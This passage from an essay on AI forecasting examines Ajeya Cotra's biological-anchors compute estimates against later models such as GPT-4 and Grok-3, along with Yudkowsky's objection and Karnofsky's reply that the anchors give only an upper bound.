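| Cotra's median after a hundredfold gain in algorithms | 1e26 | Grok-3 used almost five times as much |

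The first row comes from a reader of Cotra's 2022 update, who used a lower estimate of the brain's speed. The last row applies if algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. At that rate, they reached Cotra's limit of a hundredfold improvement before xAI released Grok-3.

Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* forecast that the largest training runs would pass the lifetime anchor around August 2030, not counting better algorithms. It projected 7.9e25 FLOP for 2025, with an upper end of 1.4e26. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6e26 FLOP, more than three times that upper end.

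PaLM, GPT-4 and Grok-3 did not change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, so a lifetime's worth of brain computation is not enough with the methods their developers used. This barely counts against Cotra's forecast, since she gave the lifetime anchor only 5% and expected machines to learn less efficiently than people. But it shows that the compute estimate means little without a specified training method. A person encounters a few billion words at most before adulthood, while GPT-4 trained on 13 trillion tokens. A person also starts with whatever evolution built into the brain, and readers of Cotra's update disagreed about whether that is a great deal or almost nothing.

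### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay. As Alexander retells the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky points out that cars don't move by contracting leg muscles and planes don't flap their wings. A telescope forms images in the same way as an eye, yet differs from it by orders of magnitude in every respect that matters. He argues that an AI developer has to use a particular algorithm, and there is no reason to expect that algorithm to need about as much computation as the brain's. The objection applies even more strongly to estimates based on evolution, which had no engineer looking for a shorter way.

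As Alexander describes it, Yudkowsky also expected Cotra's dates to be too late. He thought unpredictable changes of method were more realistic than steady gains in efficiency, and expected one of them to make AI much easier to build.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this criticism targeted assumptions the report doesn't make. In his view, the anchors only bound the date of transformative AI. If training one huge model by brute force would work, then the date when somebody can afford to do it is a rough latest date, and any cleverer method would make it earlier. On his blog, Cold Takes, he concluded only that over the next century the world would probably go from having too little compute to run a brain-sized model to having more than even cautious estimates require.

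The evidence so far supports Yudkowsky on the thresholds themselves. Chess needed tens of thousands of times less computation than Moravec's comparison suggested. Hoffmann and colleagues' discovery reduced the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but it raised Cotra's estimate. An estimate that rises when methods become more efficient can't be a good measure of the computation those methods need.

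Karnofsky's weaker claim, that the anchors give an upper bound, survives this objection because an upper bound can be far too high and still be correct. The bound is soft, since it assumes that brute force would work at all, which nobody has tested at 1e31 FLOP or more. The anchors also span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the bound gives a late date. They don't provide a lower bound, because a better method might need less computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime.

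Forecasters have moved towards Yudkowsky's earlier dates, and Alexander says most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. These dates are still unconfirmed, and Alexander notes that the change of method Yudkowsky predicted has not happened. Deep learning improved faster than Cotra assumed, largely in ways her model could have described with different inputs. Her method was therefore better than her median forecast, but anyone using it in 2020 would have had to guess the rate of algorithmic progress.

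### A threshold known only afterwards

GPT-4's date looks much firmer because OpenAI had already trained the model when outsiders estimated its compute. At the 1.23 doublings a year in the short-horizon example, a threefold error in that estimate shifts the date by only 1.3 years. The thirteen orders of magnitude between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors span 35 years at the same rate, and longer once her limits on spending and algorithms apply.

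Before 2023, nobody had a comparable threshold for GPT-4's abilities. Lohn and Musser came close to its training compute, but they started from an assumed model size, not from what the model should be able to do. GPT-4 used about 500 times less compute than Cotra's lifetime anchor, so she had no reason to expect it to be transformative, but she also couldn't use her method to predict what it would be able to do. She later compared the problem to asking how well a mouse could write code if people had bred mice for programming over thousands of years.

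The 2.1e25 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4 was enough with the methods of 2022, but even in hindsight it doesn't establish the minimum. DeepSeek later needed a sixth as much. The brain's computation is likewise enough for human intelligence, but developers can't copy the brain's method, so they don't know how much compute their own methods will need until a model works.
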